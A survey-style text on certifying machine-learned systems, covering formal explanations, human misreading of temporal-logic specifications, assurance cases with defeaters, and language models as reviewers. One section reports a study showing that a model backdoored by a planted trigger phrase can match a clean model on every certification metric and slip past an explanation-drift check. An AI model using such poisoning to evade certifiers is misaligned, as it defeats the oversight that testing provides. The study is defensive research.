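Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, a method developed partly at Airbus, reduce the cost by releasing many pixels at once. They calculate an upper limit on how much those pixels can change the answer together, because two pixels that are harmless separately may matter jointly. The table compares average results with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX:

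| Network | Input values in the explanation, VeriX+ | Time | Input values in the explanation, FAME | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME's guarantee holds, but its explanations may contain unnecessary pixels. Ruling out such pixels for the last network took 138 seconds per image. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs only one check for a different type of explanation, but its running time grows faster than VeriX's as networks get deeper.

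These guarantees cover one small image and tiny changes to it. FAME's experiments allowed changes of 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, far less than a low sun would change a photo. A list of 322 pixels is also hard to read. For now, such proofs seem most useful on small networks, for checking whether a saliency map has left out something important.

Explainability can also be a requirement on the whole system. Aviation regulators write explainability objectives in prose, whereas *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, by Finkbeiner and Siber, expresses such requirements in logic. In its example, two hiring systems produce the same decisions, but only one reveals afterwards what the recruiter wanted, so a rejected applicant can know which application would have succeeded only in that system. An algorithm can check whether a finite-state system has this property.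 For a car, a similar requirement might be that the log always contains enough information to find a change that would have prevented the crash.

### Whether good predictions are enough

Shakhovska and colleagues try to prove that explanations are necessary even when a network's answers are accurate. They consider every measure that depends only on the inputs, the correct answers and the network's outputs during certification. These measures include accuracy, calibration and coverage (how often the network's set of possible answers contains the right one).

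Their proof constructs two models that differ in one respect. The first calculates a score $s(x)$, and the second calculates

$$s'(x) = s(x) + W v,$$

where $v$ is an input that is always zero during certification. Both models then give identical answers, so every such measure is identical too. Suppose a car has a receiver for signals from roadside transmitters, but no test junction has a transmitter. One network ignores the receiver, and the other takes any signal to mean that the lane is clear. The difference appears only when a city installs transmitters.

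This gives a lower bound on monitors that use only predictions. If such a monitor raises an alarm for 5% of reliable models, it also raises one for exactly 5% of their compromised twins, which is no better than chance. A second theorem covers inputs that are almost always zero. In that case the measures differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as nonzero values become rarer.

In a synthetic test with $W = 8$, two models matched on every certification measure, but in use one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The team also planted a rare phrase in the training data of a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. Adding the phrase to other messages then fooled the model 88% of the time, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at its 90% target. Measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89% because the phrase made the task easier.

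The explanations also changed, but the results are less convincing than the paper suggests. The team measured how far the model's pattern of feature weights had moved from a reference. The poisoning raised this distance from 0.10 to 0.18, which is under the limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would still have passed. In a similar attack on a language model, an explanation check on clean text couldn't reveal the trigger, which the paper acknowledges as a limit of the approach.

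The theorem is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "certification requires access to the model's internals". It assumes that testers only observe the model on inputs from the certification distribution. A tester who can choose the inputs can switch on the roadside signal and see how the model responds, without knowing the network's weights. The explanation check also needs a trustworthy reference model, which the proof takes as given.

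None of the experiments involved a vehicle or any other system whose actions affect what it senses next, but the argument still applies to part of the evidence for such systems. Three million clean runs in ordinary traffic can't show how a system handles an input that never occurs in them, just as the earlier importance sampling missed the motorcycle without lights. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a failure search that deliberately creates unusual situations, though the search has to include that input. A certifier could reasonably ask the developer to list the inputs that stayed constant throughout testing and to run tests that vary them.

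### Explanations from language models

Language models can turn a numerical log into a readable account in seconds. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort real faults from false alarms in a simulated underwater vehicle. A small neural network predicts the vehicle's heading and raises an alarm when the measured heading is too far from the prediction. Three language models with different roles then read the data and the written requirements, and two votes out of three confirm a fault. If they vote for a false alarm, other language models adjust the detector.

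The team ran three manoeuvres with 75 random seeds each and counted how often the system judged the fault scenario correctly:

| Version | Hovering | Mapping pattern | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| With votes | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| With votes and adjustment | 100% | 89% | 93% |

The improvement is large, but each manoeuvre had only one planned fault, always at the same moment. The results also depend on which model is assigned to which role. Of four other assignments, one scored 93% and the rest scored between 44% and 56%.

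Kwon and colleagues measured whether the votes were right but didn't check the written reasons. The system also suggests new settings for the vehicle's controller, but they left running the vehicle with those settings to future work. The adjustment step accepts a new version of the detector if the alarm goes away, so a mistaken vote could cause the adjusted detector to miss a real fault.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a broader system in which language models write test scenarios, run them in a simulator, explain the failures and suggest further tests. The design is at an early stage, and the paper reports no experiments. Its estimate of 50% to 80% less validation effort comes from interviews with practitioners. In its main example, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a person near dense trees while the wind is gusting and the satellite signal is weak. A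 language model could attribute the failure to any of these conditions in equally confident language. Agrawal and colleagues warn that explanations can be invented, and they want each explanation to cite specific events in the log, mention alternatives and lead to a test that could prove it wrong.

Rerunning the simulation provides such a test. Suppose a language model reports that the car crashed in the left turn because the low sun hid the oncoming vehicle:

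1. Replay the original run unchanged. If it doesn't crash again, the simulation isn't repeatable enough for a single comparison.
2. Raise the sun and keep everything else the same, including the random seeds.
3. If the car still crashes, don't reject the explanation yet. In the example above it would crash because of the van. Remove the van as well, then put back only the sun. If the crash returns, the sun was enough to hide the vehicle.
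4. If the car no longer crashes, make an unrelated change, such as removing a parked car on another street. A crash that depends on split-second timing may disappear after almost any change.
5. Repeat the comparison with small variations in speed and distance. If 90 of 100 variations crash with the low sun and five without it, the explanation has good support. If 85 crash without it, the sun made little difference in this scene.

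The evidence then comes from the simulator, not the language model, which matters because a language model used for certification is an analysis tool that may need qualification. But the reruns support only the part of the explanation they tested. Raising the sun removes both the glare in the camera and the long shadows on the road, and either could have confused the network. To separate the two, engineers would have to remove only the glare, which they can do in a simulator.

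## Whether reviewers judge correctly from interpretable evidence

A rule or an explanation helps an authority only if the people who read it reach the right conclusion. Researchers have mostly assumed that they do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 claiming that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support. None had asked anyone but its own authors to interpret a specification, so the researchers ran an experiment that did.

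### Judging rules for a simple game

The experiment had 62 adult participants. Many were volunteers from the general public, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving facts about them. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting map and an STL specification that restricted how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved.

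Participants chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that obey it lose.

Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20. This sounds like it would lead to a win, but if the specification also allows a path through a red player, the third answer is correct.

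On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 15.

The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The specification's length and nesting depth had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex specifications.

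Participants usually recognized valid specifications but usually misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In certification, approving an unsound specification is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound specifications but also 70% of unsound ones. If 90% of submitted specifications are sound, the reviewer's approval raises the probability that a specification is sound from 90% to only 91%. The reviewer is right 75% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time by approving everything. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge reviewers, and an authority needs to know how often they approve unsound specifications.

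People's confidence also didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident even when they were wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful.

### Asking people to show their work

Hurley and colleagues, at the same laboratory, tested whether people would judge better if they had to work through examples first. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, where the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without moving next to a stationary opponent. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

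A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each path obeyed the specification.

The control group was right 62% of the time. The group that drew paths without feedback scored 66%, and the group with feedback scored 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. For the group with feedback, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16.

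The exercise might not help much because three winning paths don't show that every path wins, just as three safe left turns don't show that a car is safe. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who judged it correctly. They could follow the specification but missed how someone could obey it and still lose.

One participant had a better strategy, which was to do falsification by hand: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by calculating robustness to find runs that only just satisfy a specification, then showing those runs to reviewers.

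It is tempting to read the two studies as an improvement from 45% to 65%, but the percentages measure different things:

| | Capture the flag (2023) | Follow-up game (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from guessing evenly | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 20 points | 15 points |

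If people either know the answer or guess evenly between the options, a score of 45% with three options means they knew about 18% of the answers, and a score of 65% with two options means they knew 30%. This narrows the gap from 20 points to about 12, but the first group clearly didn't guess evenly, since they favoured "valid". The scoring also differed. In 2023, a person who correctly judged a specification invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, while in 2024 the same judgement would have counted as correct.

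The follow-up also left out eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised its average. It found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards acceptance did not clearly reappear. The bias may depend on the task, or the smaller study may have missed it.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) and nobody in the audience noticed. LTL is a relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds and uses statements that are either true or false.

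The team gave short formulas to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The students made mistakes in 23% to 24% of their translations from formulas into English, and the researchers in 15%. Writing a formula from an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the left turn, an engineer might write "if an oncoming car is near, wait". Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If no car is near at the start, the automated car can pull out in front of one that arrives two seconds later and still satisfy the formula.

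People also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "the car waits until the lane is clear" is true only if the lane eventually clears. Many people, including about half of the students in one group and nine of the 11 in another, thought the formula also allowed the car to wait forever. Other participants wanted to say that a light comes on exactly once, but wrote that it eventually comes on and then stays off, which also allows the light to flash several times first.

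Siu and colleagues reanalysed another part of this study, in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, but they also had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

Greenman and colleagues tested people without the tools engineers normally use, some of which would have caught some of the mistakes. But a tool can't detect that a well-formed formula differs from what its writer meant. A simulator's monitor applies the formula as written, so a car can pass three million runs against a requirement that nobody intended.

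### Engineers and interactive tools

Professional engineers report similar difficulties. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who found formal notation and verification results hard to understand. Another 13 participants, all familiar with formal methods, compared two reports of a conflict between requirements. One was the raw output of a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for violations of a formula. The other named the conflicting requirements and highlighted the relevant values, and most of the 13 found it quicker and easier to understand. This comparison had no control group and relied largely on opinions, which can mislead. Participants in the capture-the-flag study also preferred English text, but it didn't make them more accurate.

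Interactive tools let reviewers ask questions instead of reading a finished rule. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, which searches recordings of a simulated car on a motorway. The user picks a start, an end and a constraint from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The software turns the choices into a temporal logic formula and plays matching clips.

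After about ten minutes of training, members of the public matched queries with videos or descriptions, choosing from four options per question. On four of the six questions, about 90% of their answers were correct. Most mistakes came from ignoring the constraint or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

In a second experiment, 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a faulty car start colliding with others. Four of the eight who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed set of videos. The groups are too small to show that the tool caused the difference. The most interesting result may be that three of the five with fixed videos had the right answer but gave it up for a vaguer one, partly because they couldn't call up the clips that would have confirmed it. ASQ-IT didn't remove every bias, since one user became more confident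 in an answer that was only partly right.

Newer tools translate formulas back into ordinary language. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) have a language model write an STL formula from a requirement, then show the user a restatement of the formula. One requirement was that a blind remain closed for the next five minutes. In the restatement, the blind would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", so the mistake was obvious to a reader who knew no logic.

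People used the system in 280 sessions, covering 40 requirements and seven language models, and accepted a formula in 72% of sessions. In a separate audit, experts confirmed that 629 of 634 accepted formulas were correct. These figures are encouraging, but the user study doesn't measure how often people were right to accept a formula. With the strongest models, users accepted 92.5% to 100% of the time. A careful reviewer would accept at about this rate if nearly all the formulas were correct, but so would someone who accepts everything. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting restatements of wrong formulas.

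*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses short explanations that link each part of a requirement to part of the formula, and discusses software that draws a formula as a timeline. Both aids help readers see what a formula means, which addresses the misreadings that Greenman and colleagues found. Readers still have to decide whether meeting the formula is enough for safety.

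### What carries over to certification

Siu and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to real assessments. Professional assessors have more training, more time and more to lose from a mistake than volunteers in a one-hour experiment, and they can ask colleagues or run further tests. A computer could also have checked the answers in both games, because winning was precisely defined. Certification needs human judgement where engineers cannot define the goal that precisely, as with a requirement to take care around cyclists.

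Other differences make real assessments harder. The opponents in the games stood still, whereas drivers react. According to MIT News (2023), Siu said that the rules in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Expertise in formal methods may not make up for this, because specialists rarely practise checking specifications by hand. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

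The results also depend on the task. People did fairly well at saying what a short formula meant and at finding clips that matched a query. They did badly at deciding whether every behaviour a rule allows would succeed, which requires imagining all of those behaviours.

These results are mildly encouraging for failure descriptions. For the rule about a driver who accelerates hard twice in a row, simulation supplies the crash rate, so the assessor doesn't have to imagine every possible encounter. The assessor does have to imagine them when a developer turns the description into a safety claim, such as that the car is safe whenever the other driver does not accelerate twice, because that claim covers every other situation on the road. None of these experiments tested failure descriptions directly, so this distinction is an inference from related tasks.

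### Whether authorities need explanations

If people often misjudge interpretable evidence, an authority might do better to rely on test results alone. In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue for giving more weight to results. They use "validation" to mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, which is narrower than checking that it serves its intended use safely. Their main objection to explanations is that a misleading one can be worse than none, because people may trust a system's advice without verifying it. Making a complex system explainable can also be expensive, delay its deployment or reduce its accuracy. Testing outcomes avoids these drawbacks and gives regulators a common benchmark. For example, a diagnostic tool that has proved reliable can be useful to doctors who don't know how it works.

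They still say that developers should provide explanations where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that validation must not become an excuse for opacity. They also want independent audits and continued testing after deployment.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that good test results are not enough. When a conventional aircraft fails, investigators can often trace the failure back step by step, which helps to establish who is liable. They cannot do this with a learned system that has only passed tests, and those tests may not include the rare events that matter most. Explanations could reveal that a model relies on a coincidence in its training data before that coincidence stops holding in use.

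Vinuesa and colleagues propose that engineers compare explanations with known physics, check whether the explanations stay stable in unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. These checks would give regulators an "interpretable audit trail". They acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and that explanations regulators cannot interpret are no basis for accountability. They argue for the audit trail but do not show that it would help regulators make better decisions.

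*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper on AI governance, also criticises reliance on behavioural tests. It calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if what testers observed doesn't support what the developer claims. By this standard, a claim based on a clean test record is fragile when it extends to situations outside the test. But a claim based on an explanation is fragile too if only the developer can check whether the explanation reflects what the network computed.

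The human studies weaken both positions, most obviously the one that relies on the audit trail. A record that reviewers misread doesn't protect anyone, and reviewers biased towards acceptance could approve a system they shouldn't because its explanation is plausible. Translating the record into plain English may not solve this, because the English versions in the capture-the-flag study led to no better judgements than the formulas.

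Outcome validation also depends on human readers. Someone has to write down what counts as a failure, and even experienced researchers got 28% of their LTL formulas wrong. Someone also has to judge whether the tests cover the conditions of use. For very rare failures, outcome tests alone need an impractical number of trials, such as the 3 billion failure-free hours needed for a catastrophic aircraft failure. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's case therefore seems strongest for systems whose mistakes are frequent enough to count, such as a diagnostic tool, and weakest for an airliner or a self-driving car.

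For such vehicles, rerunning the crash, for example with a clean lens, means the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether an explanation sounds convincing. Someone still has to judge whether the test was the right one.

An authority could also test its own reviewers by inserting known errors into review material, such as a formula with a missing "always", and counting how many they catch. As with the 59 paired simulator tests, catching all of 59 independent errors would support a miss rate below about 5%. The authority would also have to include sound material, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

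## Arguing from test results to a safety claim

A reviewer can judge every test result correctly and still approve an unsafe car, because the results may not be enough to show that the car is safe. An assurance case explains how the evidence is supposed to support the safety claim, so that a reviewer can challenge that reasoning as well as the evidence.

### The parts of an assurance case

The claim is a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, and the argument explains why they support the claim. The context specifies what the claim is about, such as the ODD and the software version. An assumption is a statement the case accepts as true without proof.

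Vague claims are hard to test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes the top claim that a system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". No test result can contradict this claim until someone decides which risks are unacceptable.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used way to draw an assurance case. In GSN, rectangles contain claims, known as "goals". Parallelograms contain "strategies", which explain how smaller goals support a larger one, and circles contain evidence, known as "solutions". Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. A hollow diamond marks a goal that has no support yet.

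### A small case for the left turn

In this invented example, an algorithm searches for failures in version 1 of a car's software and finds 500 simulated crashes. In 400 of them, the oncoming driver brakes and then accelerates hard within two seconds. In new runs with this behavior, the car crashes 30% of the time. Engineers change the planning software, and version 2 completes 3,000 more runs of this kind without a crash. To compare the simulator with a real car, testers also run 59 tests both in simulation and on a track. The car never fails a test on the track that it passed in simulation.

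In GSN, the developer's case could look like this:

- Goal 1: The car crashes in fewer than two of every million unprotected left turns.
  - Context: dry junctions in daylight, software version 2.
  - Assumption: one oncoming driver in 1,000 brakes and then accelerates hard.
  - Strategy: separate the turns that fit the failure description from all others, then show that the simulated results hold on the road.
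  - Goal 2: Turns that fit the description add less than one crash per million turns. Solutions: the failure description and the repair test.
  - Goal 3: All other turns add less than one crash per million turns. Solution: the failure search.
  - Goal 4: The car does no worse on the road than in the simulator. Solution: the simulator credibility report.

The arithmetic for Goal 2 works. By the formula for failure-free tests, 3,000 clean runs support a crash rate below 1 in 1,000 for turns that fit the description. If those are 1 in 1,000 of all turns, they add less than

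$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

or one crash per million turns. The other goals are in worse shape:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure search | Version 1 can crash in the 500 situations found | Crashes that the search missed, how often any of them happen, and everything about version 2 |
| Failure description | Most of the known crashes share a pattern | The 100 crashes that don't fit it |
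| Repair test | Version 2 rarely crashes in the situation that the engineers repaired | Whether the repair causes crashes elsewhere |
| Credibility report | The simulator gives false confidence in less than about 5% of tests like these | Rarer errors, and how often real drivers brake and then accelerate |

The search found 100 crashes that count against Goal 3, but the goal looks as well supported as the others in the diagram because an arrow leads from it to a solution.

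### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes between defeaters that rebut a claim, those that undermine the evidence, and those that undercut the step from the evidence to the claim.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to resolve defeaters in an assurance case. Until someone investigates a defeater, the part of the case it targets counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that part. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the case stands. If it confirms the defeater, the developer must either change the case, and possibly the system, or accept the defeater as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the risk is small enough.

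The 100 crashes outside the description rebut Goal 3. No argument can refute this defeater, so the engineers have to repair the faults behind those crashes too. If 3 million simulated turns drawn at random from ordinary traffic then produced no crashes, that result would support the goal.

Another defeater is that a repair may create new failures. If version 2 hesitates halfway through the junction, a car behind it might not stop in time. The failure search can't rule this out because it was run on version 1. Testers can answer the defeater by repeating the search on the new version, and the 3 million random turns would also help. But repairing the other 100 crashes produces version 3, and the repair test covered only version 2. It takes less work to finish all the repairs, freeze the software and then run every test on the same version.

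The disturbance model may also be wrong. If one driver in 100 brakes and then accelerates, rather than one in 1,000, the limit in Goal 2 rises from one crash per million turns to ten. Only recordings of real traffic can establish the true frequency. If 70 drivers in 100,000 recorded turns behaved this way, testers could claim with 95% confidence that the frequency is below 1 in 1,000. The recordings would have to come from junctions like those in the ODD.

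The most damaging defeater undercuts the step from the simulator to the road. The 59 paired tests can't rule out false confidence in up to 5% of tests, while Goal 1 allows only two crashes per million turns. Showing through real driving that the system meets this limit would take about 1.5 million turns without a crash. The doubt is also too large to accept as a residual risk. The developer could limit the claim to simulated traffic and use it to support a trial with a safety driver, but the limited claim wouldn't support Goal 1.

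### A taxonomy of real defeaters

The attacks above came from looking at one case and asking what could be wrong with it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, wanted a more systematic method. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters and added arguments of their own about small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from 10 papers. Two of the researchers classified the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories. The examples here apply the categories to the left turn:

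| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Nobody has found another way to crash, so there isn't one |
| Context | A technician has mounted the camera at the wrong angle |
| Evidence validity | The traffic recordings come from a city with unusually patient drivers |
| Requirements | The requirement covers contact with vehicles but not with pedestrians |
| Structure | The main camera and its backup share a power supply |
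| Adversarial | Someone deliberately jams the radar |
| Uncertainty | Drivers react to automated cars in a way that nobody has anticipated |

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that six arguments are a small basis for a general checklist. They also warn that a fixed checklist may discourage people from thinking of new defeaters. They have not yet tested whether reviewers find more problems when using the checklist.

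Some of the taxonomy's fallacy labels also need care. A run of 100 independent flights without a failure supports a failure rate below about 3%, so "safe because it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" is not simply an example of the gambler's fallacy, as the taxonomy labels it. The mistake is to conclude that the drone is safe enough when a 3% failure rate would be far too high.

Finding a defeater is of little use if the next reviewer can't tell how it was handled. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record with 16 documentation criteria, based on 46 papers. A card covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, the response to it, and the remaining risk.

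In the main example, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, it can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists glare, partly hidden objects and radar clutter as triggers, but the proposed fix only keeps the camera from pointing near the sun. A reviewer can spot this mismatch because the card puts the triggers and the fix on the same page. The card correctly lists the defeater as open.

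### How much confidence the case deserves

Eliminative argumentation makes defeaters the basis of the whole case. The developer starts with the claim that the turn is unsafe, lists every reason why it might be, and tries to refute each one. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* describes the use of this method for software that monitors a robotic arm in human spaceflight. The paper considers, among other risks, that operators may trust the software too much and become complacent.

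The main objection is that the list may be incomplete. If $D_1, \ldots, D_n$ are the reasons on the list, engineers can usually show that each of them would make the turn unsafe. But refuting them all proves that the turn is safe only if the reverse is also true:

$$\text{unsafe} \Rightarrow D_1 \vee D_2 \vee \cdots \vee D_n.$$

The developer can refute every reason on the list and the car may still hit a motorcycle without lights, if nobody thought of that case. The left-turn case avoids an incomplete list by dividing all turns into those that fit the description and those that don't, but this only moves the unknown failures into Goal 3.

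John Rushby of SRI International and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. It aims for deductive steps, in which the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are. Reviewers must also judge that no credible new information would change their conclusion. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) combines this logical test with probabilities, critical debate and an assessment of residual risks.

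Learned components are a problem for this approach because nobody understands them well enough. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that, from this perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of learned perception in self-driving cars. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes having simpler components guard the learned ones. For the left turn, a conventional controller could stop the car whenever an oncoming vehicle is too close. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the goal as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

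The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that the guard may also need machine learning to see the oncoming vehicle. Suppose the car's main perception system misses one vehicle in 10,000 and the guard's misses one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both systems miss the same vehicle once in 10 million. If the guard fails half the time that the main system does, perhaps because low sun blinds both, they both miss one vehicle in 20,000, which is 500 times as often. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warn developers not to assume independence and recommend using experimental data on how failures coincide.

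A numerical score expresses confidence in each part of the case as a probability and combines the results. One common method adds up the doubts:

$$\text{doubt in the top claim} \le \sum_i (1 - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in part $i$. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the top claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, the sum of doubts guarantees only 65% overall. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 70%, but multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent.

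The main objection to numerical scores is that many of the inputs are guesses. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to simulate a panel of experts so that other people can reproduce the estimates, but the estimates can still be wrong. *Certus* (2025) uses fuzzy sets, which express confidence as a matter of degree without requiring an exact probability. This avoids false precision but doesn't make the judgement better informed.

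Even an accurate score can sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure that a car crashes once in a million turns, but if they are wrong, it crashes once in 1,000. The expected rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000051,$$

or 51 crashes per million turns. Almost all of the risk comes from the 5% doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues use confidence scores to balance effort across the case and to allow less costly assurance for less risky systems, not to decide whether a case passes. This seems the most defensible use. In the left-turn case, a score would show that the developer should spend the next month on the simulator rather than on another repair test, even if nobody trusted the exact number.

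### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a safety argument for a machine-learned component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages, each with a GSN pattern for the developer to complete. For a network that detects oncoming motorcycles, the stages could be:

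1. Scoping: engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole car and work out what the network must contribute.
2. Requirements: they turn this into measurable targets for performance and robustness, such as finding 99.9% of motorcycles within 80 metres, including in low sun.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
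4. Learning: they train the network, test it and record why they chose this design.
5. Verification: testers check the requirements with data that the developers did not use.
6. Deployment: engineers integrate the network into the car, test it there and plan how to handle its errors.

With AMLAS, the developer can therefore include in the argument an independent statement of what the system is intended to do, which training images can't provide. AMLAS does not establish whether 99.9% is enough. It is also meant mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not for cars that keep learning on the road.

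UL, a US standards and testing organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 as a standard for autonomous products. The standard requires a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, but not GSN or any other particular notation. The case must cover the complete product throughout its life, including its ODD, machine learning, maintenance and interactions with people outside the vehicle.

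Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are topics and pitfalls for the developer to consider. Some are mandatory, some can be skipped if the developer explains why, and some are optional. The standard also requires an independent assessment and calls for developers to keep checking the safety case against experience on the road.

UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so the developer has to propose a target and defend it. This suits a new technology, but two developers could both conform while accepting very different risks. An assessor could also confirm that a developer has responded to every prompt without finding the overall argument convincing.

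*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops reusable templates for AI systems in general. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use and combines them into patterns. In one pattern, for systems with no agreed correct answer, the developer argues that the system is no worse than the existing one. For the left turn, the developer could compare the system with human drivers. Another pattern covers updates, which matter because the system owner may not control a supplier's changes to a model. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it does not show how well the patterns work for vehicles.

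Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are cautious about such extensions. They expect that combining them will go "some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

### Language models as reviewers

Real assurance cases are much longer than the left-turn example. Yu and colleagues mention that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They had four language models review four cases, including one for the part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software that predicts how other road users will move.

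The models checked whether the argument was understandable, well formed, clearly expressed and convincing. A human assessor then rated the 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5:

| Model | Average rating, simple prompt | Average rating, detailed steps and an example | Usefulness when criticising the argument, detailed steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
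| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

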